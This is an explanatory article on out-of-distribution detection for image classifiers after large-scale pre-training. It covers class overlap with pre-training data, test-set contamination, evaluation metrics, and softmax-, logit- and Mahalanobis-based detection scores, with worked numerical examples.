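# Out-of-distribution detection after large-scale pre-training when test classes overlap with the pre-training classes

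## The detection task and the three datasets involved

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier can name, called the in-distribution (ID) classes. An ordinary classifier assigns one of its own labels to any input. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that a medical system without a detector will seriously misdiagnose an unknown disease. They also distinguish the task from anomaly detection, which usually learns from normal examples without class labels, and from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on inputs that do belong to an ID class.

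Most research on the task trained the classifier from scratch on ID images alone, so its training data included none of the OOD classes. Many classifiers are now pre-trained on a much larger dataset, which often includes the classes the detector should flag.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a Vision Transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, pre-trained on the image collection ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, and then tested whether it could flag pictures from a related set, CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned classifier has labels for wolf and leopard but none for the CIFAR-10 classes dog and cat, although ImageNet-21k contains many pictures of dogs and cats.

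The pre-training data is ImageNet-21k, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021). The better-known ImageNet-1k, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, is a subset of it. The ID data is CIFAR-100, which has 500 training and 100 test images per class. The OOD test data is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Both CIFAR datasets consist of colour images of 32×32 pixels. The class lists published by Krizhevsky, one of the datasets' creators, have no names in common, but some classes are similar. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10's truck class excludes.

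In pre-training, the network learns from the large collection. Engineers then replace its last layer with a new one that has a single output per ID class, and fine-tune on the ID images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, initializes the new layer as a D × K matrix of zeros. D is the length of the feature vector, the network's internal description of an input just before the last layer, and K is the number of ID classes, which is 100 for CIFAR-100. The new layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. Replacing the old layer discards the output for "dog", but the features that fed it remain, at least at the start of fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues updated every weight in the network during fine-tuning. Linear probing takes less compute because it trains only the new layer. At test time, the detector must separate OOD images from ID images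 that were not used in training.

Pre-training can be supervised or self-supervised. In supervised pre-training, the network learns to predict labels that people have given the images, which pulls images of the same class together in the feature space. Self-supervised pre-training uses no labels. The network learns from a task made from the images themselves, such as filling in masked patches, so it can train on far larger collections. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that the model family in *DINOv3* (2025) trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

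### Two meanings of "near"

Researchers have long sorted OOD inputs by their distance from the ID classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Fort and colleagues count CIFAR-10 as near-OOD because both datasets show animals and vehicles. They count SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, as far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect.

For a network trained from scratch on the ID images, that is the only distance to consider. Pre-training adds another, the distance from the pre-training data, and Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, argue that it affects detection as well. They use the name PT-OOD for OOD inputs that resemble the pre-training data; "familiar" is a plainer word for the same thing. The two distances vary independently. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and ImageNet-1k as the pre-training set, all four combinations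 occur:

| | Familiar from pre-training | Unfamiliar from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the ID classes** | An ImageNet photograph of an American alligator (CIFAR-100 has a crocodile class) | A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture of a truck (CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class) |
| **Far from the ID classes** | An ImageNet photograph of a manhole cover | A house-number digit from SVHN |

The standard benchmarks also use "near" differently for different datasets. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) grouped the OOD sets for CIFAR by what the images show. They found ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes too diverse for that, so they grouped its OOD sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore means hard for existing detectors, and whatever makes a set hard, including its relation to the pre-training data, has already influenced the grouping.

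### Counting class overlap

The truck's placement in the table's upper right cell is debatable. ImageNet also contains trucks, so the picture counts as unfamiliar only because of how it looks.

Class overlap occurs when an OOD test class, or one very close to it, is also in the pre-training data. One way to count it is to compare class names without looking at the images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) report in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21k classes overlap with CIFAR-10, and in their conference slides they call CIFAR tests of networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k invalid for this reason. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, but many ImageNet classes can overlap with each one because ImageNet's classes are much narrower. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that ImageNet has more than 100 dog classes, one per breed, where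 CIFAR-10 has one.

Counting overlapping classes by name takes judgement. For ablation experiments with the smaller ImageNet-1k, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, removed 153 classes that they considered related to CIFAR-10. Another team might choose different classes. ImageNet-21k labels also vary in how specific they are, because each image has just one label, taken from any level of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Ridnik and colleagues show two pictures of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". Deleting the class "cow" from the pre-training data would therefore leave some of the cows in.

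Removing duplicate images does not remove class overlap. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and *How to train your ViT?* (2021) both deleted pre-training images that also appear in later test sets. A network trained this way cannot have stored the particular dog in a test image, but it has still trained on thousands of other dogs.

Miyai and colleagues define familiarity more strictly, calling an OOD input familiar only if it resembles the pre-training data in both class and appearance. Their familiar test sets are held-out ImageNet photographs, which were not in the pre-training data but look just like it. They class CIFAR pictures as unfamiliar because enlarging them from 32 pixels to the network's 224-pixel input size makes them blurry, unlike ImageNet photographs. The CIFAR-10 test therefore contains no familiar data by their definition, even though its classes overlap heavily with the pre-training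 classes.

The stricter count is useful for designing experiments, but Miyai and colleagues overstate the reason for it when they write that the pre-trained network "would not have information on such images". In their own experiments, a single linear layer on top of frozen ImageNet-1k features classified CIFAR-10 images with 90.73% accuracy for one standard network and 92.52% for another. That would not be possible if the features held no information about blurry dogs and ships. Appearance is better understood as a matter of degree, because low resolution weakens the link to the pre-training classes but does not remove it.

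Whether test images are familiar in class or appearance also depends on the pre-training set. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika shrank ImageNet images to 32 pixels before pre-training on them, so CIFAR images match their pre-training data in appearance as well. For a network pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, photographs from iNaturalist (plants and animals) and SUN (scenes) look like the pre-training data, but the versions in use leave out its classes. Miyai and colleagues treat these same photographs as familiar to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. There is little alternative, since nobody has a class list for a collection of that kind. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) makes a similar observation about language models, noting that the boundary between ID and OOD has become blurry for those trained on web-scale text.

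### ID contamination

Class overlap is easy to confuse with ID contamination, a labelling error in which a supposedly OOD image shows something that one of the ID classes covers. A CIFAR-10 dog is a legitimate OOD input for a CIFAR-100 classifier, however many dogs the pre-training data contained, because the classifier has no dog label. The test is therefore correctly labelled, and the overlap only raises the question of how to interpret a good result.

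Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k and found contamination in all of them. The share of contaminated images was 59.5% in Places, a set of scene photographs, and 41.6% in SSB-hard, but only 2.5% in a selection of plants from iNaturalist. Some contamination is categorical, meaning the OOD class itself falls under an ID class, as "hayfield" does under "hay". The rest is incidental, as when a picture labelled "table knife" also shows a plate, which is an ImageNet-1k class. Categorical contamination is easy to miss even in careful work. For example, Miyai and colleagues use "digital clock" as an OOD class for CIFAR-100, which has a class "clock".

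Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues built Species, a set of over 700,000 images of organisms, to have no classes in common with ImageNet-21k, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 57.0% of the images they sampled from it. Its largest group is fungi, and most of those fall under the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom". SSB-hard also contains ID objects, and all 980 of its classes come from ImageNet-21k, so they overlap with the pre-training classes of a network trained on that dataset. As a cleaner alternative, Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves.

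Training images of the "OOD" class can also leak more directly, into the data that define the ID side. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) creates this fault on purpose to test a method for finding it. With this fault, the detector is given the OOD class as an example of what to accept, whereas under class overlap only the pre-training data contain that class.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

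A detector consists of a score S(x), which assigns each input x a number, and a threshold λ. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a detector that accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. A common score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the classifier's top class. Other scores measure how far the feature vector of x lies from those of the ID training images. The user chooses λ separately, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

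Two measures are most common in the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

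Suppose five OOD inputs score 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and five ID inputs score as follows:

| ID score | OOD scores below it |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 2 |

Five ID inputs and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. The ID input has the higher score in 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. (A tie would count as half.) For FPR@95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. Four out of five is only 80%, so all five must pass, which lowers λ to 0.40. Three OOD inputs, at 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, also pass, so FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%.

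The same change in scores can affect AUROC and FPR@95 very differently. If the lowest-scoring ID input had scored 0.65 instead of 0.40, AUROC would rise from 84% to 92%, while FPR@95 would fall from 60% to 20%. A few ID inputs with low scores can therefore greatly increase FPR@95 while barely reducing AUROC.

Papers also differ in whether they treat ID or OOD inputs as positive. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, as in the calculation above. Version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the original toy set, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores 0.75 or lower. This wrongly rejects the ID inputs at 0.70 and 0.40, so FPR@95 is 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR@95 values from different papers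 are comparable only if the papers use the same one.

The toy set can also show how ID contamination distorts the metrics. Suppose the OOD picture that scored 0.75 has an ID object in the background. Its high score was correct, and the picture should be removed from the test set. Without it, AUROC is 18/20, or 90%, and FPR@95 is 2/4, or 50%, though the detector has not changed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that removing such pictures from real test sets reduced a Vision Transformer's false positive rate by more than half in some cases.

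## Why softmax confidence misses unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector uses only the classifier's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a score. The last layer has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each of the K ID classes. It turns the feature vector h into K logits, and the softmax turns those into probabilities:

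z_k = w_k · h + b_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

MSP = the largest p_k

Using MSP as an OOD score relies on the softmax probabilities being more evenly spread for inputs that have no correct label. They often are, but neither the softmax formula nor ordinary training guarantees it.

### A forced choice among the ID classes

The probabilities of the K ID classes always add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". Each p_k estimates how likely class k is, given that the input belongs to one of the ID classes. With two classes, MSP cannot fall below 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when the two logits are equal. There is no particular reason to expect equal logits from an unfamiliar input.

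Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to distinguish CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no MSP threshold could separate the two.

The exponential also turns a small gap between logits into high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 4 gives odds of e^4, or about 55 to 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, the classifier's top probability averaged 91%.

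*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large family of networks, softmax confidence eventually rises as inputs move further from the training data. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computes a piecewise linear function. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays inside a single linear piece. There, the logit for each class k has the form α(v_k · x) + a_k, so the gap between two logits grows linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical v_k in that piece, the top probability approaches 1 for almost every x. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows this rise but doesn't prevent it.

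Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and α cannot grow forever. It does not cover Vision Transformers either, since their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It still rules out a general guarantee that softmax confidence will be low on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits fade to zero with distance from the training points, gives nearly equal probabilities to far-away inputs. The problem therefore comes partly from the softmax formula and partly from the logits that go into it.

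### The overall level of the logits

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. An input with logits (5, 1, 0) and one with logits (2, −2, −3) have the same MSP, although the first matches its best class much more strongly.

Two other scores preserve the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues use the maximum logit, the largest z_k. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logarithm of the summed exponentials, log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)], and call its negative the energy. Here, "energy score" means the logarithm itself, without the minus sign, so higher values indicate ID inputs.

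| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | 2 | 2.02 |

Liu and colleagues show that log MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels the increase they share. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an ID image an MSP of 1.0 and an OOD image of a house-number digit an MSP of 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

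Across six OOD sets, the energy score reduced that classifier's average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC on Textures, a set of close-up patterns, fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The energy score therefore helped mostly at the 95% threshold and changed the overall ranking little.

It is not obvious why the overall level of the logits should be informative, because the usual training loss is computed from the softmax probabilities and so also doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. ID inputs commonly have a higher level, but the loss does not enforce this. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of ID data because it raises the logit of the correct class, but training also lowers the other logits.

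*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits, but that OOD logits tend to be flatter, with a lower peak and higher values elsewhere. The paper proposes scoring inputs by the average gap between the top logit and the others. This gap is 4.5 for both rows of the table, so the score ignores the overall level of the logits, as MSP does. However, it weights all the other classes equally, whereas MSP depends mainly on those closest to the top. Some of the information lost in the softmax may therefore concern the lower-ranked classes rather than the level.

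### Feature directions that the last layer ignores

Maximum logit and energy can only use what reaches the logits, and much of the feature vector may not. To see how much is lost, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_K). The probabilities then depend only on the K − 1 differences between z_K and the other logits. Each difference is

z_j − z_K = (w_j − w_K) · h + (b_j − b_K)

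and so depends on h only through its projection onto one direction, w_j − w_K. Together, the probabilities depend on at most K − 1 directions in the feature space. If the features have D dimensions, at least D − (K − 1) independent directions have no effect on them. A 10-class layer on 768-dimensional features ignores at least 759 directions, and a 100-class layer ignores at least 669.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes two kinds of direction that softmax confidence ignores. Most of them lie in the null space of the weight matrix, so moving along them changes no logit. Moving along one further direction raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Maximum logit and energy respond to that direction, but for the 10-class layer they still ignore at least 758 of the 768 directions.

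A three-feature classifier for cats and dogs shows both kinds. Its features measure pointed ears, a long snout and wings, in that order. The cat weights are (2, −1, 0), the dog weights are (0, 2, 0), and the biases are zero.

| Photograph | Features (ears, snout, wings) | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 4 | 4.02 |
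| Bat | (2, 0, 9) | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Another cat | (5, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.982 | 8 | 8.02 |

The bat has pointed ears like a cat, and its wing feature is far stronger than any other feature in the table. But both wing weights are zero, so the bat's logits are identical to the first cat's, and no score computed from the logits can separate the two animals. The second cat differs from the first along the direction (3, 2, 0), which raises both logits by 4. This changes the maximum logit and energy but not MSP.

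The weights for wings are zero because of how the layer is trained. The update to a weight is proportional to the value of its feature, so if no cat or dog photograph activates the wing feature, its weights never change. In a new layer that starts from zeros, as in the original Vision Transformer recipe, they stay at zero.

Logits can ignore some directions in feature space, and this matters more after pre-training. A network trained from scratch on cats and dogs might never develop a wing feature, so its logits would have little to ignore. A network pre-trained on a collection with birds and bats probably has one, and that feature may respond strongly to a bat in the test set. The feature vector can therefore contain information about a familiar OOD class that is missing from the logits. Linear probing is the clearest case because it leaves the pre-trained features unchanged. The effect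 of full fine-tuning is harder to predict. The loss does not directly push the features along ignored directions, but changes to earlier layers can still strengthen, weaken or redirect the information in those directions.

The number of ignored directions is largest when there are few ID classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 2,048 features, has at least 1,049 ignored directions. A Vision Transformer with 768 features may have none, because 999 differences are enough to cover the feature space. It can still lose information if some weights are small. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights help separate the known classes but weaken features that would distinguish unknown ones.

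The directions a classifier ignores, called its null space, can help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) showed that adding a null-space component to a legitimate input leaves the output unchanged. In *ViM* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues describe the resulting images as unlike any in-distribution image, though the classifier remains highly confident. They also tested a score based on how much of the feature vector lies outside the null space. For a network trained on ImageNet-1k, it detected Textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than every logit-based or softmax-based score they compared. It did worse on iNaturalist, where Wang and colleagues think detection requires fine distinctions between similar classes, which this score does not use.

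Zöngür and colleagues similarly found that the less influential directions helped most with far-OOD inputs. For near-OOD inputs, the methods they tested improved when those directions were removed. This is some evidence against looking there for familiar classes that resemble the ID ones, but it may not apply to pre-trained networks. Their explanation for the far-OOD result is that training leaves these directions close to their random starting values, whereas a pre-trained network's starting values come from training on many other classes. These experiments show that ignored directions can carry useful information, but they do not test whether that information includes knowledge of familiar OOD classes.

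### Doubt about the label and doubt about the input

A low MSP can mean that the input belongs to no ID class, or that it belongs to an ID class the classifier cannot distinguish from others. Li and colleagues call the first OOD uncertainty and the second label uncertainty. A photograph of a dog that could be any of three similar breeds has high label uncertainty, but it is clearly ID if all three breeds are ID classes.

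Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit for this reason. Suppose the dog's logits are 8 for each of the three breeds and 0 for a fourth class. The breeds split the probability, so the MSP is only 0.33. An OOD picture with logits (3, 0, 0, 0) has an MSP of 0.87, so MSP wrongly ranks it as more in-distribution than the dog. Maximum logit (8 for the dog, 3 for the OOD picture) and energy (9.10 and 3.14) both rank them correctly.

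The more ID classes there are, the more often this should happen. In their experiments, replacing MSP with maximum logit on CIFAR-10 raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, AUROC on Textures rose from 80% to 87%. With 365 scene classes as the ID set, the average rose by almost ten points, but much of that came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of other kinds of scene, a much more realistic test, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

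Li and colleagues tested this confusion on ImageNet-1k images to which human annotators had given several valid labels. The classifiers were much less certain about these images than about other ID images. The researchers compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21k images chosen to have no semantic overlap with the ImageNet-1k classes, and the AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 60%. The logit-based methods they tested had the same weakness, so the correction in the dog example does not fully carry over to real images.

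The opposite error, low label uncertainty on an OOD input, is also common. Li and colleagues found that all the logit-based methods performed close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures. ID contamination may explain part of this result, because Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that pictures in this class often show zebras, an ImageNet-1k class. The finding about images with several labels does not have this problem, because those images are known to be ID.

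Li and colleagues then measured 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR@95 for MSP was 66.5%. The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) were also above 60%. Ambiguous ID images help explain these high rates, because a threshold low enough to accept 95% of ID images, including many ambiguous ones, also accepts more OOD images.

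For a ResNet-50, maximum logit reduced FPR@95 on Textures from 66.2% to 54.4% but increased it on ImageNet-OOD, the nearer test, from 77.4% to 80.4%. Larger networks did better but still made many errors. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP wrongly accepted 83.2% of images with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with a very large Vision Transformer pre-trained on web-scale data.

The same researchers also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, MSP had an FPR@95 of 95.6%, about what a random score would give. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the ID data, so its pairs belong to the ID classes despite their new style and are not OOD in the sense used for the image tests. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is a better test of a new task. MSP wrongly accepted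 82.6% of the QNLI pairs as ID.

Li and colleagues conclude that no small change to the score can fix a classifier trained only to tell in-distribution (ID) classes apart, because it may never learn what distinguishes an out-of-distribution (OOD) class from them. Pre-training weakens this argument for the network's features, since the network may have learned the OOD class too. It improves maximum softmax probability (MSP) much less, because MSP still measures only how strongly the classifier favors one ID class over the others.

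### Why MSP remains a strong baseline

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven methods on many ImageNet-1k classifiers, using their hand-checked NINCO images, and found that few consistently improved on MSP across classifiers, despite its faults. On a pre-trained Vision Transformer, maximum logit had a clearly lower average false positive rate than MSP, but nearly all of the gain came from the easier OOD classes, and it was no better than MSP on the hardest ones.

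A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and MSP can do that even when its probabilities are badly inflated. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise was usually even more confident about real digits, so MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested MSP on text, where it separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95% when used with a film-review classifier. With a newsgroup classifier, it reached only 75% on posts from newsgroups left out of training.

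MSP also improves as classifiers become more accurate. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) studied a closely related task in which a classifier must flag images from classes held out of its training. On the standard small benchmarks, it found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones. Across different kinds of network on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that MSP's average false positive rate on NINCO fell roughly in line with rising accuracy.

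Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why more accurate classifiers detect OOD inputs better. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an OOD input. But calibration is defined only for inputs whose correct label is among the known classes, so good calibration doesn't guarantee low confidence on OOD inputs. A simpler explanation is that a better classifier is unsure about fewer ID images, which allows a higher confidence threshold. Fewer OOD inputs would then be accepted as ID, even if confidence on them stayed the same.

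However, accuracy does not explain all of the benefit of pre-training. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pre-trained networks had lower false positive rates with MSP than other networks of similar accuracy. For all but one of the networks they tested, the best detector used the feature vector directly, as the Mahalanobis score does, so it could use feature directions that do not affect the logits.

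## Scores that measure distance in the feature space

In the three-feature example, the bat had the same logits as a cat, but its feature vector was far from that of any cat or dog. Distance scores use this distance directly. The best known is the Mahalanobis score, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2018. It needs a trained classifier and the ID training images, but no further training or OOD examples.

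### Building a Mahalanobis score

The first step is to run every ID training image through the network and record its feature vector h. Averaging the vectors of each class c gives a class mean μ_c. The next step is to measure how far the vectors spread around their own class means:

Σ = the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, where c is each image's own class

Σ is a D × D covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. All the classes share one matrix because a single class rarely has enough images to estimate its own. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, so with 768 features, a matrix estimated from one class would have no inverse.

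For a new input with feature vector h, the distance to class c and the score are

d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

S(x) = −(the smallest d_c)

Although d_c is a squared distance, squaring does not change the ranking. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ divides the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction, so a deviation counts for more where ID inputs vary little.

Suppose a network has two features, one for an animal's apparent size and one for wings. The cat mean is (0, 0) and the dog mean is (10, 0). Within each class, size has a variance of 9, wings have a variance of 0.25, and the two features are uncorrelated.

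| Input | Features (size, wings) | Plain distance to the cat mean | Mahalanobis distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cat | (4, 0) | 4 | 16/9 = 1.78 |
| Bat | (0, 2) | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 |

Both inputs are closer to the cat mean than to the dog mean. Plain distance ranks the bat as a more typical cat than the other input, but Mahalanobis distance ranks it as far less typical, because cats often differ by 4 units in size but almost never by 2 units in wings.

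### Relative Mahalanobis

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that this score works well on far-OOD inputs but often fails on near-OOD ones. To find out why, they split the distance into a sum with one term for each independent direction in the feature space. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images had larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, but those terms still added random variation to the total, which hid much of the difference.

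Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the ID features, ignoring the class labels. It has mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, and d_0 is the distance of the input from it:

relative distance = (the smallest d_c) − d_0

An input now counts as ID if one particular class fits it much better than the ID data as a whole. In directions where the classes do not differ, d_c and d_0 are nearly equal, so they cancel out. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this change raised AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%, slightly above MSP's 80.14%.

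The correction helps most when the pre-trained features have not been fine-tuned. Ren and colleagues used the language model BERT to detect requests to a virtual assistant that matched none of its known intents. Without fine-tuning, relative Mahalanobis raised AUROC from 75.48% to 91.98%. After fine-tuning, the plain score reached 97.92% and the relative score 97.62%. The plain score was also higher for a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, at 94.42% compared with 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, which would leave little to correct.

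A DNA classification task was an exception. Even after fine-tuning, the plain score achieved 55.87%, against 72.04% for the relative one. The plain score had peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, when the classifier was less accurate, and then declined, so its performance can depend on when fine-tuning stops.

The cat and dog example also shows a drawback of the cancellation. If the two classes are equally common, the single Gaussian has mean (5, 0). Its variance for size is 34, which includes the gap between the class means, while its variance for wings remains 0.25.

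| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to the single Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cat | 1.78 | 0.03 | 1.75 |
| Bat | 16 | 16.74 | −0.74 |

The relative score ranks the bat as more in-distribution than the cat. Cats and dogs do not differ in wings, so the wing direction cancels out of the score, even though it holds the only evidence that the bat is out-of-distribution.

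The relative score always depends on at most K − 1 directions in the feature space, where K is the number of ID classes. The total spread of the ID features is the spread within classes plus the spread of the class means, and K means can differ in at most K − 1 directions. After rescaling by Σ, d_c and d_0 cancel in all the others. Softmax probabilities have the same limit, though the directions may differ. Ignoring the other directions may help detect near-OOD inputs, which tend to differ from the ID classes in the same ways as those classes differ from one another, but it makes the score worse at detecting inputs that are unusual in an entirely new way.

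### kNN and ViM

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales each feature vector to length 1, measures the distance from the new input to every ID training image, and uses the k-th smallest distance. It needs no class labels, but the detector must store all the training features. Bitterwolf and colleagues followed the usual advice for ImageNet-1k and set k to 1,000. Each class has only about 1,200 training images, so the thousandth neighbour may lie at the edge of the class or outside it. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, kNN weights every direction equally, regardless of how much the ID features vary along it.

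ViM, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which ID features vary most (512 of them for a network with 768 features) and measures the length of whatever part of the new feature vector lies outside them. Multiplying that length by a constant α gives an extra "virtual" logit v for an imaginary OOD class. The constant puts v on the same scale as the classifier's top logits. The softmax then includes the extra class:

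p_OOD = exp(v) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) + exp(v)]

In the earlier example, the first cat and the bat both had logits (4, 0), and the bat had a wing value of 9. Suppose that wings lie outside the main ID directions and that α is 2/3. The bat then has a virtual logit of 6 and a p_OOD of 0.88, while the first cat has a virtual logit of 0 and a p_OOD of 0.02.

### Eleven methods on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested MSP and ten other methods on 26 ImageNet-1k classifiers, averaging the false positive rate over NINCO's 64 classes. Their full results show how often each method came first:

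| Method | Networks on which it had the lowest average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the class means (two versions) | 13 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 6 |
| Mahalanobis | 2 |
| ViM | 2 |
| ReAct | 2 |
| Maximum logit | 1 |
| MSP, energy, KL-matching, kNN | 0 |

Cosine similarity, a very simple method, accounted for half of the wins. It compares the direction of the feature vector with that of each class mean and ignores the vector's length. ReAct caps unusually large feature values and then computes the energy score, so it is not a distance score.

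The best single detector combined the Mahalanobis score with a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Its average FPR@95 was 27.5%, compared with 31.2% for relative Mahalanobis on the same network, 32.6% for ViM, 51.9% for MSP and 62.7% for kNN. Most NINCO classes also occur in ImageNet-21k, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pre-training did not help substantially more on those classes than on the others.

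The Mahalanobis score did not carry over well to other networks. On a SwinV2, another kind of transformer with the same pre-training data and slightly higher accuracy, the score's FPR@95 was 62.8%, worse than MSP's 51.1%. It did worse than MSP on 11 of the 26 networks. Relative Mahalanobis did worse than MSP on only four, which makes it the safer choice for an untested network.

The Mahalanobis score's results on a single class can vary greatly between networks. With the Vision Transformer, it accepted none of NINCO's gramophone images as ID. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, it accepted 87.5% of them. MSP accepted none with the same ConvNeXt, so the network's output contained the information needed to reject these images, but the Mahalanobis score did not capture it.

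### Plain black and white images

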